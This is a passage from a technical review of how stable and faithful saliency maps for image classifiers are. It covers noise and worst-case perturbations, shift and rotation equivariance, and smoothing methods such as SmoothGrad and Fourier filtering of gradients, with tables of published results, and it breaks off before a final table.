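If every bright pixel in a map moves one place to the right, top-k overlap can fall to zero, although a viewer would hardly notice. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that such measures make maps seem more fragile than they are and random noise look like a strong attack. They propose measures that give credit when a bright pixel moves only a short distance.

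Let A be the k highest-scoring pixels before the change and B the k highest-scoring pixels after it. Let N(A) contain every pixel within w places of a pixel in A, counting diagonally as well as straight, so that w = 1 gives blocks of 3 by 3 pixels and w = 3 gives blocks of 7 by 7. The locality-sensitive versions of precision and recall are

precision = |A ∩ N(B)| / k and recall = |N(A) ∩ B| / k.

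Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an original one nearby. With w = 0, both equal ordinary top-k overlap. Kamath and colleagues adapt rank correlation similarly, averaging each map over small windows before ranking the pixels.

They also spread out top pixels that crowd into one part of the object. A program picks the highest-scoring pixel, excludes its neighbours, and repeats this with the remaining pixels until it has k. In one flower photograph under a worst-case search, top-1,000 overlap was 0.14 and recall within two pixels was 0.40. The spread-out selection raised that recall to 0.95.

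For integrated gradients on two sets of small images, handwritten digits and clothing, a worst-case search reduced top-100 overlap to about 0.4. Precision within one pixel stayed above 0.9, so most of the important pixels had barely moved. The next table gives results for random changes on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50.

| Network and method | Top-1,000 overlap | Recall within 3 pixels | Recall within 3 pixels, spread-out selection |
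|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary, integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Adversarially trained, plain gradient | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Adversarially trained, integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The scores are higher partly because the test is easier. If 1,000 pixels are scattered at random over an image of 227 by 227, their 7 by 7 neighbourhoods cover about 62 percent of it. Two unrelated maps of this kind would therefore have a recall of 0.62, compared with an overlap of 0.02. To correct for chance, one can subtract the chance level from the score and divide by the largest possible gain above that level. With this correction, the plain gradient's score for the ordinary network rises only from 0.37 to 0.44, and that of integrated gradients stays at about 0.25. The correction is rough because the selected pixels in real maps are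 not scattered evenly. Spreading them out makes their neighbourhoods cover more of the image, which raises the chance level further.

The objection to top-k overlap is still sound, and the digit and clothing results support it well because a one-pixel neighbourhood is small. The ImageNet numbers are weaker support. They are consistent with the general area of high saliency persisting while many individual pixels within it change.

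Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps of flower photographs before and after a change, and report that 70 percent of the answers agreed with their measure. They counted an answer as agreement if the participant thought the maps were the same, preferred the altered map, or found the maps different but both related to the photograph. Only a preference for the original map counted in favour of top-k overlap. Because the categories were so uneven, the survey provides little evidence of how similar the maps looked.

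In the table, the plain gradient map of the adversarially trained network has less top-1,000 overlap than that of the ordinary one, whereas Bansal and colleagues found far higher rank correlation after adversarial training. The two teams used different noise and different measures. However, Kamath and colleagues saw steadier integrated gradients maps after adversarial training on smaller datasets, and DeepLIFT's overlap on ImageNet rose from 0.29 to 0.56. Any claim that adversarial training steadies saliency maps should therefore specify the dataset, method and measure.

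Results for random noise also vary widely between datasets. When Kamath and colleagues raised or lowered each pixel by 8 steps in 128-by-128-pixel flower photographs, integrated gradients kept a top-1,000 overlap of 0.82 and a rank correlation of 0.96. Ghorbani and colleagues found an overlap below 0.30 for the same method and size of change on ImageNet.

### Unstable maps and unstable predictions

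A map can also change because the model's prediction has changed. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, made 1,000 noisy copies of a small photograph. With uniform noise of up to 0.05, their network misclassified about half of the copies, and with noise of up to 0.06 it misclassified 85 percent. An experimenter who compared the maps without checking the predicted labels would blame the saliency method for changes caused by misclassification.

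Kiourti and colleagues average the change in the map over images that stay close to the original and whose raw score for the predicted class differs from the original's by no more than a set amount. They limit the change in score because the score can change a great deal while the label stays the same. To find these images, they train a separate image generator for each photograph.

Kiourti and colleagues tested this measure on digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, each with a well-trained and a badly trained network. On CIFAR-10, the two networks had accuracies of 83.9 and 56.9 percent. An older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients as the least stable method for the good CIFAR-10 network but fourth for the bad one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset. The researchers take this as a sign that it separates the stability of the method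 from the quality of the model.

The ranking of the methods could stay constant for a simpler reason. The measure uses the plain distance between two maps, so a method whose values are always small will tend to do well unless the experimenter first brings all the maps to the same scale. Matching the network's scores for the two images also doesn't remove the network's influence, because the gradient of a sharply curved model can change greatly between images with exactly the same score.

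Whether to separate instability in the saliency method from instability in the model depends on the purpose. Someone choosing between saliency methods wants to know which instability comes from the method. A doctor looking at one X-ray can't rely on a map that changes completely after a little noise to show where to look, whatever the cause. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make a similar distinction between debugging a model, where unstable influences may belong in the map, and learning about the thing it models, where they probably do not.

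### Ordinary use and tampering

Tests with random noise are a better guide to ordinary use than worst-case searches, because camera noise makes two photographs of the same scene differ slightly. On ImageNet photographs, these tests suggest that the general area of high saliency often stays the same under such noise, but the exact set of brightest pixels in the map does not. A user can check a map by adding faint noise to the image several times and recomputing the map each time. Details that disappear in most of the new maps deserve little weight.

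A saliency map that is stable under independent noise can still be unstable under other everyday changes, such as a change in lighting, which alters many pixels together. In the toy model S = sin(100a) + cos(100b), a and b are the mean brightness of an image's left and right halves. The model's map is unstable when the whole image gets slightly brighter. But raising or lowering every pixel of a 224 by 224 image at random by 8 steps hardly changes the map, because the pixel changes nearly cancel and each mean shifts by only about 0.0002.

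Worst-case searches matter when somebody has a reason to alter the image. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor using a map to decide where to take a biopsy. The experiments show that a person who can edit the image and compute the network's derivatives can change which regions the map highlights without changing the diagnosis. A plausible map is therefore weak evidence about an image from an untrusted source. The searches do not show how often such changes arise by accident, and random noise is very unlikely to reproduce one. Only a mathematical guarantee covering every change up to a given size could show that a map is safe from tampering.

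## Experiments with shifted and rotated images

Experiments with shifts and rotations test whether a saliency map moves with the image. Such changes are common in ordinary photography, where a slight turn of the camera can shift the whole scene by a pixel or tilt it by a few degrees. Unlike adversarial perturbations, they occur without anyone searching for them.

### The test and its controls

The experimenter computes the saliency map M(x) of an image x, applies a transformation T to the image, and computes the new map M(Tx). The experimenter then undoes the transformation on the new map and compares the result, T⁻¹M(Tx), with M(x). Some researchers instead transform the first map and compare T M(x) with M(Tx). If T only reorders pixels, both methods give the same score.

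Shifting an image pushes a strip of pixels off one edge, and experimenters handle this in two ways. For small images, Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, lets the lost pixels re-enter at the opposite edge, so any failure must come from the network. For larger photographs, Zhang takes two slightly offset crops from a bigger picture, which is closer to what a camera does but means the crops differ in one strip of real content. Rotation leaves empty corners, so Wang and Wang (2021), in *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*, set the corner pixels to zero in both maps before comparing them.

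Rotating an image by a few degrees or shifting it by half a pixel also resamples it, which blends neighbouring pixels. A half-pixel shift turns a single dot of brightness 1 into (0.5, 0.5), and shifting it back gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The cosine similarity to the original dot is then 0.82, or 0.67 if the dot is shifted both horizontally and vertically. A speckled map can therefore lose a third of its similarity to the original without any change in the model. To measure this loss, the experimenter can transform M(x) and undo the transformation without running the classifier again. The transformation also blurs the input image, so it helps to compute a map for a copy that has been rotated and rotated back.

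Undoing the transformation on a saliency map requires care when the image has been resampled. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that if a model is invariant under an invertible linear transformation T, its gradient map M satisfies M(Tx) = (T⁻¹)ᵀM(x). Multiplying by Tᵀ therefore recovers M(x) exactly, and software does this when it backpropagates through the rotation step. Rotating the map back is equivalent only if T is orthogonal. Their experiments use quarter turns and reflections, which only reorder the pixels of a square image, although the network they tested was also designed for 45-degree turns.

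Interpreting the similarity score also requires knowing what unrelated maps score by chance. If the maps show the magnitudes of derivatives that follow a normal distribution, two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of about 0.64. A fixed round blob in the centre of the frame scores 1 under every rotation. Comparing the maps of unrelated photographs in the same way gives a suitable baseline.

### Why a one-pixel shift changes a convolutional network

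A convolution that moves one pixel at a time is equivariant, except at the edges. Equivariance fails when a layer skips positions. Zhang's example is max pooling in pairs on a row of eight values. The last two rows of the table add the gradient to this example, assuming the score is the sum of the pooled values and ties go to the left-hand pixel.

| | Original | Moved one place left |
|---|---|---|
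| Signal | 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 | 0,1,1,0,0,1,1,0 |
| After max pooling | 0,1,0,1 | 1,1,1,1 |
| Gradient at the signal | 1,0,1,0,1,0,1,0 | 0,1,1,0,0,1,1,0 |
| Gradient with the shift undone | 1,0,1,0,1,0,1,0 | 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 |

The shift changes how the values are paired. In the original signal, the two neighbouring ones are in the same pair, so only one of them receives gradient. After the shift they are in different pairs, so both are selected and receive gradient. The two maps in the last row share two of their four bright pixels, the number expected by chance. The score also doubles from 2 to 4.

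Moving the signal by two places avoids this problem because the same values stay paired. Each further layer with a stride of two doubles the shift needed for an exact match. When Zhang compared the feature maps inside a VGG network before and after every possible shift, all layers up to the first subsampling step were perfectly equivariant, and each later subsampling step increased the mismatch.

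Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, use the sampling theorem to explain the problem. A signal can be rebuilt from regularly spaced samples only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest spatial frequency. Otherwise fast variation appears as slow variation, an effect called aliasing, and the samples depend on where the sampling grid falls. The last layers of InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks they tested, keep only one position in 60 along each axis. Azulay and Weiss therefore expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

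### How often the prediction changes

Azulay and Weiss shifted 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel and recorded how often the top label changed. They used the same shift for every image and did not search for one that would change the label. In one version, they moved the crop window by a pixel. In another, they shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels across, placed it on a black background and shifted it there.

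| Network | Label changes, moved crop | Label changes, small picture on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 7% | 19% |

The often-quoted figure of 30 percent comes from the small pictures on a black background. Filling the background with colours extended from the photograph did not remove the problem.

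Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly placed crops teaches networks to ignore such shifts mainly for pictures that resemble the training photographs, in which the object tends to be large and central. The chance of a changed label was close to zero for typical pictures but approached 30 percent for the least typical ones, even after this training. A saliency experiment on well-framed photographs may therefore make a network look more stable than it would be on distant or off-centre objects.

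### Blurring before skipping

Zhang's remedy splits max pooling into two steps. The network first takes the maximum at every position, a shift-equivariant step, and then blurs the result before skipping positions. With blur weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the two pooled signals in the example become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75), which still differ but both add up to 3.

The blur improves the gradient even more. Each of the eight maxima now contributes 0.5 to the sum regardless of the grid's position, so in this small example the gradient map shifts exactly with the signal.

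This exactness disappears once a ReLU follows. Azulay and Weiss blur a single spike and keep every second value, which gives (0, 4, 4, 0) for one position of the spike and (1, 6, 1, 0) for the next. Both add up to 8, but a ReLU that responds only to values above 5 is off everywhere in the first case and on at one place in the second. Moving the spike therefore changes the gradient through that ReLU from zero to nonzero.

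Blurring brought modest gains on ImageNet. Zhang measured consistency, the share of images that keep their label between two random shifts. For ResNet50, it rose by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the strength of the blur, and accuracy also rose slightly. Azulay and Weiss found that shifting a small picture on a black background by one pixel still changed the label about 15 percent of the time in networks that used blurring. A network trained on CIFAR-10 without any subsampling was fully invariant to shifts and about as accurate as one with subsampling, but this design needs too much computation for large photographs.

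### Newer models

Scale has done more to stabilize a network's labels than its internal representations. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop window by one pixel on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They examined both the label and the list of numbers the network uses to represent the picture, which they used to find the most similar of 1,300 other images. "Any shift" in the table gives the share of photographs for which none of the allowed one-pixel moves changed the result.

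| Model | Same label, random shift | Same label, any shift | Same match, random shift | Same match, any shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| AFC | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

OpenCLIP and DINOv2 learned from very large image collections. AFC is a convolutional network built to be exactly invariant to shifts that wrap around the edge, but a realistic one-pixel shift could still change the matching image for about one in ten photographs. The matching test is the more relevant one for saliency maps because the gradient passes through the network's internal activations, which can change a lot even when the label stays the same.

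Vision transformers are sensitive to shifts for reasons of their own. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch, and many transformers add a code for each patch's absolute position. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, rebuilt the transformer XCiT with filters that prevent aliasing and a form of attention whose output shifts with the image. When shifts wrapped around the image edges, the share of predicted labels that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 91.4 to 99.5 percent for whole-pixel shifts and from 89.8 to 99.4 percent for half-pixel shifts. Accuracy hardly changed (82.0 against 81.8 percent), but the filters make the network slower.

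Shifman and Weiss suggest keeping the network unchanged and selecting which crop of the image it receives. Their program scores every possible crop by a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. If the same crop scores highest before and after the camera moves, the network receives identical pixels. Any saliency method without randomness then returns an identical map, which moves with the crop. With DINOv2, this raised the value in the last column of the table from 62.4 to about 95 percent but lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. They did not compute saliency maps, so the benefit for maps is an inference from how the method works.

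### Scores for invariance and equivariance

Crabbé and van der Schaar examined the explanations themselves. For a set G of transformations, their two scores are

Equiv(x) = average over g in G of s[M(gx), g M(x)]

Inv(x) = average over g in G of s[E(gx), E(x)],

where s is cosine similarity for numerical explanations and the share of matching entries for yes-or-no ones. The equivariance score is for saliency maps, which should move. The invariance score is for explanations E that should stay the same. Some of these list the training examples that most influenced a prediction, and others state which human concepts, such as "vehicle", the network detects in the input.

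They chose networks that are invariant by design, so that most failures could not be blamed on the model:

| Data | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings | Shifts in time |
| Molecules, as graphs | Reordering the atoms |
| 3D objects, as clouds of points | Reordering the points |
| Film reviews, as word counts | Reordering the words |
| Clothing images (FashionMNIST) | Shifts |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100 and STL-10) | Quarter turns and reflections |

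The saliency methods included integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP (which averages gradients at points between the image and random baselines) and three methods that replace parts of the input.

In theory, the plain gradient's saliency map is guaranteed to move correctly with the image as long as the transformation is orthogonal. Integrated gradients and input times gradient involve a pixel-by-pixel product, which moves correctly only if the transformation only reorders the pixels. The baseline must also look the same after the transformation, which is true of an all-black image but not of a photograph or random noise. Replacing one pixel at a time with a baseline value works under the same two conditions.

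Methods that rank training examples by the model's loss are invariant without further conditions, but methods that use an internal layer to rank examples or detect concepts are invariant only if that layer is.

The experiments agreed with these predictions. Gradient SHAP and feature permutation, which both use random baselines, lost equivariance even on exactly invariant networks. In five FashionMNIST examples, the Gradient SHAP maps had cosine similarities of only 0.06, 0.08, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.21, although the network's predictions stayed the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose these examples to illustrate failure, so they don't show average performance. But because the network is invariant, the fault must lie with the saliency method. A user could check for this kind of fault by running the method twice on the same image.

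### Nearly invariant networks

Most classifiers are only nearly invariant, and their gradients may not be equivariant. The network for CIFAR-100 and STL-10 can break its built-in symmetry during training. Its predictions stayed almost invariant, but its gradients lost their equivariance. Networks for heartbeats and clothing behaved similarly when they learned invariance from shifted training examples instead of having it built in. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe removing the built-in invariance by replacing a final averaging step with a layer that keeps each position separate. Their architecture tables also show max pooling in these networks but not in the invariant ones, so pooling may explain part of the lost equivariance.

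A short calculation explains how the gradient can fail while the prediction holds. Let D(x) = S(gx) − S(x) be the change in the score when the image moves. Differentiating both sides gives

∇D(x) = gᵀM(gx) − M(x).

When g is orthogonal, the right-hand side is the mismatch between the two maps after undoing the move. The error in the map is therefore the gradient of the error in the score. A small error can have a large gradient. For example, the ripple 0.01 sin(1000x) has a height of only 0.01, but its slope reaches 10.

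Typical maps lost considerably less similarity than the published examples of failure suggest. In those examples, DeepLIFT maps on STL-10 had similarities of 0.66 to 0.72. On CINIC-10, a different dataset with the same classes, the averages were 0.87 for integrated gradients, 0.85 for DeepLIFT and 0.81 for Gradient SHAP.

A noise test can't replace a test of equivariance. On heartbeat recordings, explanations that changed more under small random perturbations also tended to be less equivariant, but the correlation ranged only from −0.23 for feature ablation to −0.62 for integrated gradients.

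Crabbé and van der Schaar also prove that averaging an explanation over all the transformations in a group makes it invariant. They tested this on concept detectors for heartbeats and clothing, and invariance rose steadily with the number of transformed copies until it was perfect. They did not test it on saliency maps, where the average needs one more step, because each map must move back before it joins the others:

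M̄(x) = average over g in G of g⁻¹M(gx).

This average is exactly equivariant. For orthogonal transformations, it is also the gradient of a second classifier, which averages the original classifier's score over all the transformed copies of the image. The averaged map is stable because the second classifier is invariant, but the map may describe the original classifier poorly at any single position.

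### A classifier trained to produce consistent maps

Wang and Wang built SITE, a classifier whose map is part of its calculation. SITE turns an image into a grid of features z and generates a grid of weights wᵢ, called a prototype, for each class i. The map for a class is the grid of products wᵢz, and the raw score for the class is their sum. During training, SITE also processes randomly moved images and moves their prototypes back. A penalty applies if these prototypes don't match the features of other images in the class.

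The self-consistency score is the average cosine similarity, outside the empty corners, between the transformed saliency map of the original image, T M(x), and the saliency map of the transformed image, M(Tx). The test used CIFAR-10 images, with rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to half the image.

| Method | Applied to SITE | Applied to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.88 | 0.84 |
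| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Plain gradient | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.12 | 0.25 |

SITE's own maps scored higher than those from every other method. On untransformed images, SITE reached 89.2 percent accuracy, compared with 86.2 percent for a ResNet-18 trained on the same data.

The comparison favours SITE in two ways. SITE was trained for almost the same property that the score measures. Its maps are also grids of 16 by 16 cells enlarged to 128 by 128 pixels, and resampling degrades these far less than it degrades speckled maps. The plain gradient's score of 0.72 is hard to interpret without a chance level, since unrelated maps of magnitudes could score about 0.64. The formula also doesn't require the predicted label to stay the same after the image is transformed, so some of the lost similarity may come from changed predictions.

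Wang and Wang argue that SITE's maps are faithful because the prediction is a sum of their values. This holds for the feature grid, but enlarging the grid assumes that each cell depends on the pixels beneath it, which they acknowledge is a rough approximation. The prototypes also depend on the image, so the products don't show how the score would change if the image did.

### Shifts on a Swin transformer

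Newer evidence comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backwards through a network, dividing it among the units in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 6 and 2. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extends LRP to transformers that merge patches or restrict attention. It breaks these networks down into weighted sums, products of activations, normalisations and reorderings, each with its own rule.

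Under their equivariance theorem, the relevance map moves with the image, provided that the activations in every layer also move with it and the score stays the same. This is because every unit then shares its relevance in the same proportions as before, only at a new position.

Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, doesn't meet the condition. Its smallest version, Swin-T, uses 4-pixel patches and windows 7 patches wide, so a first-stage window spans 28 pixels. Each later stage doubles the patch size, giving windows of 56, 112 and 224 pixels. A shift that lines up with the windows in every stage must therefore be a multiple of 224 pixels, the full width of the image.

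Nishankar and colleagues shifted the input images to Swin-T by whole windows. The activations departed from perfect equivariance by about 0.07. The rank correlation between relevance maps was about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. The relevance maps became less consistent as the activations departed further from equivariance. They conclude that their map "tracks the model rather than the image".

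The correlation with the activations supports this, but the gap between the two methods doesn't show that HiLRP tracks the model better. The plain gradient is by definition the model's exact local response, and it can change a lot when the activations change slightly. HiLRP treats attention weights as constants and gives extra weight to positive contributions, which smooths the map and leaves out part of that response. The test also moved images by many pixels, so it doesn't show how either map responds to a one-pixel shift.

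### Whether a map should follow the image

Wang and Wang require the highlighted region to stay on the same part of the object, which is reasonable if the map is meant to teach the user about the object. Shifting an X-ray image slightly does not move the lesion within the patient, so a highlight that jumps to other tissue does not help a radiologist decide where to look. The position of the pixel grid depends on the camera rather than the object, so a change in the map that depends on it could reasonably count as noise.

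However, requiring a saliency map to shift with the image can make the map wrong about the model. Suppose a classifier uses only every second pixel and computes x₁ + x₃ + x₅ + x₇. The signal 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 scores 2, and so does 0,1,1,0,0,1,1,0, which is the same signal shifted one pixel to the left. The classifier uses only the left pixel of each bright pair in the first signal and only the right pixel in the second. A faithful map stays on the odd pixels both times, so the cosine similarity between the two maps after undoing the shift is zero. A map that moved with the image would have a higher similarity but would mark the wrong pixel of each pair in the second signal.

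The second argument is stronger when the map is meant to explain a particular prediction. A developer looking for weaknesses needs to see that the classifier depends on the grid, and a map made to follow the image would hide that dependence. Someone who wants to know about the object can average maps over many positions, provided the result is labeled as an average. If the network is exactly invariant, the plain gradient serves both aims, and Crabbé and van der Schaar limit their strict requirement to that case. They still expect a high score from a nearly invariant network.

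With an ordinary classifier, the experimenter has to find out whether the map or the model is unstable. Running the method twice on the same image reveals any randomness in the method, and moving the map and then returning it to its original position reveals errors from resampling. If these don't fully explain the mismatch, the experimenter can get more direct evidence by covering the same part of the object before and after the image is moved and comparing how much the classifier's score drops. Different drops show that the model relies on that part more in one position than in the other. If the drops are equal, the model relies on it equally in both positions, and the change in the map reflects only the model's response to much smaller changes in the image or a fault in the method.

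Wang and Wang tested saliency maps by covering the pixels that a map of the original image ranked lowest, then moving the image and checking whether the classifier still recognised it. As more pixels were covered, accuracy fell most slowly with SITE's maps, except when less than about a fifth of the pixels were covered. They attribute this exception to the corners, where many low-ranked pixels lie and where moving the image often pushes the covered area out of view.

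## Averaging and filtering when the map is computed

SITE produces steadier maps because its designers trained it to do so. Other remedies work with an existing classifier, leaving its weights and predictions unchanged and altering only how the software turns derivatives into a map. Each of these remedies steadies the map by discarding some information, so users need to know what it discards.

### SmoothGrad

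SmoothGrad dates from 2017 and is still the usual baseline. The software adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this n times and averages the results:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M(x + εᵢ).

Each εᵢ is a new draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, independent for every pixel. Smilkov and colleagues got the best balance between a clean map and a recognisable object with σ between 10 and 20 percent of the image's range of pixel values, though the best level varied from image to image. For an image that uses the full range, this is 25 to 51 of the 255 brightness steps, which a viewer would notice as grain. Averaging more than 50 noisy copies brought little visible improvement.

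Computing a map for every copy takes time. On one graphics card, Muzellec and colleagues computed 100 plain gradient maps in 0.78 seconds and 100 SmoothGrad maps in 46.6 seconds.

Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye because they considered measuring map quality an unsolved problem. In a random sample of 200 photographs, SmoothGrad's highlights stayed on the object more consistently than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. The improvement was greatest when the object stood against a uniform background. For photographs with two objects, they subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other, and SmoothGrad separated the objects better than the other methods. They thought the improvement might also come from noise disrupting some textures more than others.

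### The gradient of a blurred model

A short proof shows exactly what SmoothGrad computes. Let

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ε)]

be the average score over all possible noisy copies of x. If the image changes by a small δ, every noisy copy changes by the same δ, so

S_σ(x + δ) − S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ε + δ) − S(x + ε)] ≈ E[M(x + ε)]·δ.

The factor in front of δ is the gradient of S_σ, so the average of the signed maps is the plain gradient map of a second model whose score is S_σ. This holds even though a ReLU network has corners, because its slope has an upper limit and Gaussian noise lands exactly on a corner with probability zero. Wróbel and colleagues show that averaging over noise is a convolution with the noise distribution. Blurring a photograph is also a convolution, but this one blurs the score across the space of possible images, so S_σ is a blurred version of the classifier.

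The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) has a slope that varies between −9 and 11. Averaging f over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.003, which is less than one brightness step, multiplies the sine term by exp(−(1000 × 0.003)²/2), or about 0.011. The averaged function is x + 0.00011 sin(1000x), and its slope stays between 0.89 and 1.11. With σ = 0.001, the slope would still vary by about 6 on either side of 1.

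These figures assume infinitely many noisy copies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) distinguishes the expected map from the average over a finite sample. In the sine example, the slopes of individual copies have a standard deviation of about 7, so an average over 50 copies is typically off by 7/√50, or about 1. This is as large as the slope being estimated and nine times the remaining ripple. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies. In a saliency map, such errors can look like new speckle, and they change each time the software draws new noise.

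The proof also requires signed derivatives. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, positive and negative slopes cannot cancel. With σ = 0.003, the absolute slope of f averages about 6.4, compared with a slope of about 1 for the blurred function, so most of the result still comes from the ripple. Taking the absolute value after averaging avoids this problem.

Two variants are designed in a way that breaks the identity. SquareGrad averages the squares of the derivatives, and VarGrad computes their variance. In the sine example, these values are about 51 and 50, so both methods mainly measure how much the slope fluctuates.

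A SmoothGrad map shows how the model's average score over noisy copies of an image would respond to a small change in that image. Mehrpanah and colleagues treat this averaged model as a surrogate for the original and measure a map's faithfulness by how far the surrogate's frequency content differs from the original's. A user can run a simpler check by classifying the noisy copies. If many of them get a different label than the original image, the map describes a model that behaves differently from the one in use.

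Some of the noisy copies also contain pixel values outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) links part of the noise that remains after smoothing to these samples. At σ = 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, half of the draws for a black pixel fall below zero, but only about 1 percent of those for a mid-grey pixel leave the range. Clipping the negative values to zero would brighten the black pixel by 0.08 on average, so the copies would no longer be centred on the original image.

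### A low-pass filter on the gradient

A filter can remove speckle directly. FORGrad, the method of Muzellec and colleagues, computes the Fourier transform of the gradient, sets all spatial frequencies above a cut-off to zero and converts the result back. It does this before any further step in the saliency method, such as multiplying the gradient by the image. Filtering added only about a tenth of a second to the time for 100 plain gradient maps.

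Because the filter is symmetric, the filtered map's value at a pixel is exactly the rate at which the original model's score changes as a small blurred spot centred on that pixel brightens. SmoothGrad instead measures how a blurred model responds to changes in single pixels.

Muzellec and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each combination of network and saliency method. They tried values from 224, which removes nothing, down almost to zero on 1,280 ImageNet photographs, kept the one with the highest faithfulness score, and tested it on 1,280 other photographs. For input times gradient on ResNet50V2, the best cut-off was 10. At 5, the highlights became too diffuse to interpret.

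Their faithfulness score is the difference between two measurements, insertion and deletion. Insertion starts with a blank image and adds pixels from the highest saliency to the lowest, recording the class probability along the way. Deletion starts with the full image and removes pixels in the same order. A good map should give high probabilities during insertion and low ones during deletion. The table gives the results for ResNet50V2, including a version that filters the finished map.

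| Method | No filter | Filter on finished map | Filter on gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Input times gradient | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

A filtered plain gradient scored higher than unfiltered SmoothGrad and took about a fiftieth of the time. The filter also raised SmoothGrad's score a lot, for example from 0.11 to 0.17 on the vision transformer. This suggests that much of the fine detail survives averaging over noisy copies.

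Filtering had a mixed effect on stability. When the researchers added noise to the image, filtering reduced the change in the plain gradient map from 0.67 to 0.53, but it barely reduced the change for SmoothGrad (0.22 to 0.21) and slightly increased it for integrated gradients (0.72 to 0.76).

The faithfulness gains depend heavily on how the test removes pixels. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced removed pixels with random noise instead of a constant value, filtering raised SmoothGrad's score only from 0.18 to 0.21, though it still raised the plain gradient's score from 0.17 to 0.28. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, filtering lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.11 to 0.07.

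A smooth map might also have an unfair advantage, because a connected patch of an object is easier to recognise than the same number of scattered pixels. To check for this, Muzellec and colleagues scored meaningless maps. Randomly placed blobs got −0.02 and randomly scattered dots got 0.04, so smoothness alone did not raise the score in this test. However, a randomly placed blob often misses the object, so a harder test would use a blob fixed at the centre of the frame, where photographers tend to put their subject.

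### Softer switches in the backward pass

For a ReLU network, much of SmoothGrad's computation goes into estimating how often each ReLU is on. The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only when every ReLU along it is on. Noise in the image changes which paths contribute but not the weights along them, so the average gradient depends on the share of noisy copies in which each path contributes.

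Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, use the network's structure to avoid some of SmoothGrad's sampling error. SmoothGrad treats the whole network as one function and estimates its average derivative from a few samples, because more would take too much computation. Their method, SmoothDiff, splits the average derivative across the parts of the network and smooths only the non-linear parts that cause shattered gradients. Hill and colleagues report that it improves on SmoothGrad in both quality and speed.

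If noise makes the input to a ReLU vary around −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the ReLU is on in about 31 percent of the noisy copies. The ordinary backward pass multiplies the gradient by 0, because the ReLU is off for the original image, while the smoothed backward pass multiplies it by 0.31.

Multiplying such values along a path can give the wrong average. If two ReLUs are always on in the same half of the copies, the path through both is open in half of the copies, but the product of their separate averages is 0.25. Multiplying the averages is therefore exact only if the ReLUs' on/off states are uncorrelated.

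Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) explicitly make this independence assumption in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*. Their soft pullback runs the original network forward and softens the ReLU and max-pooling decisions only in the backward pass. For a pooling block with the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, ordinary backpropagation gives the entire gradient to 0.9. A softmax with a temperature of 0.3, their setting for pooling, would give about half to 0.9 and 36 percent to 0.8. A small change in the image then shifts these shares slightly instead of moving the whole gradient to another value.

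The method resembles the softplus maps of Dombrowski and colleagues, but those also change the forward pass. Attempts to manipulate the softplus maps left more visible traces in the image than attempts to manipulate ordinary maps.

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested soft pullbacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows averages for ResNet-50. Focus is the share of saliency that falls on the correct pictures in a mosaic.

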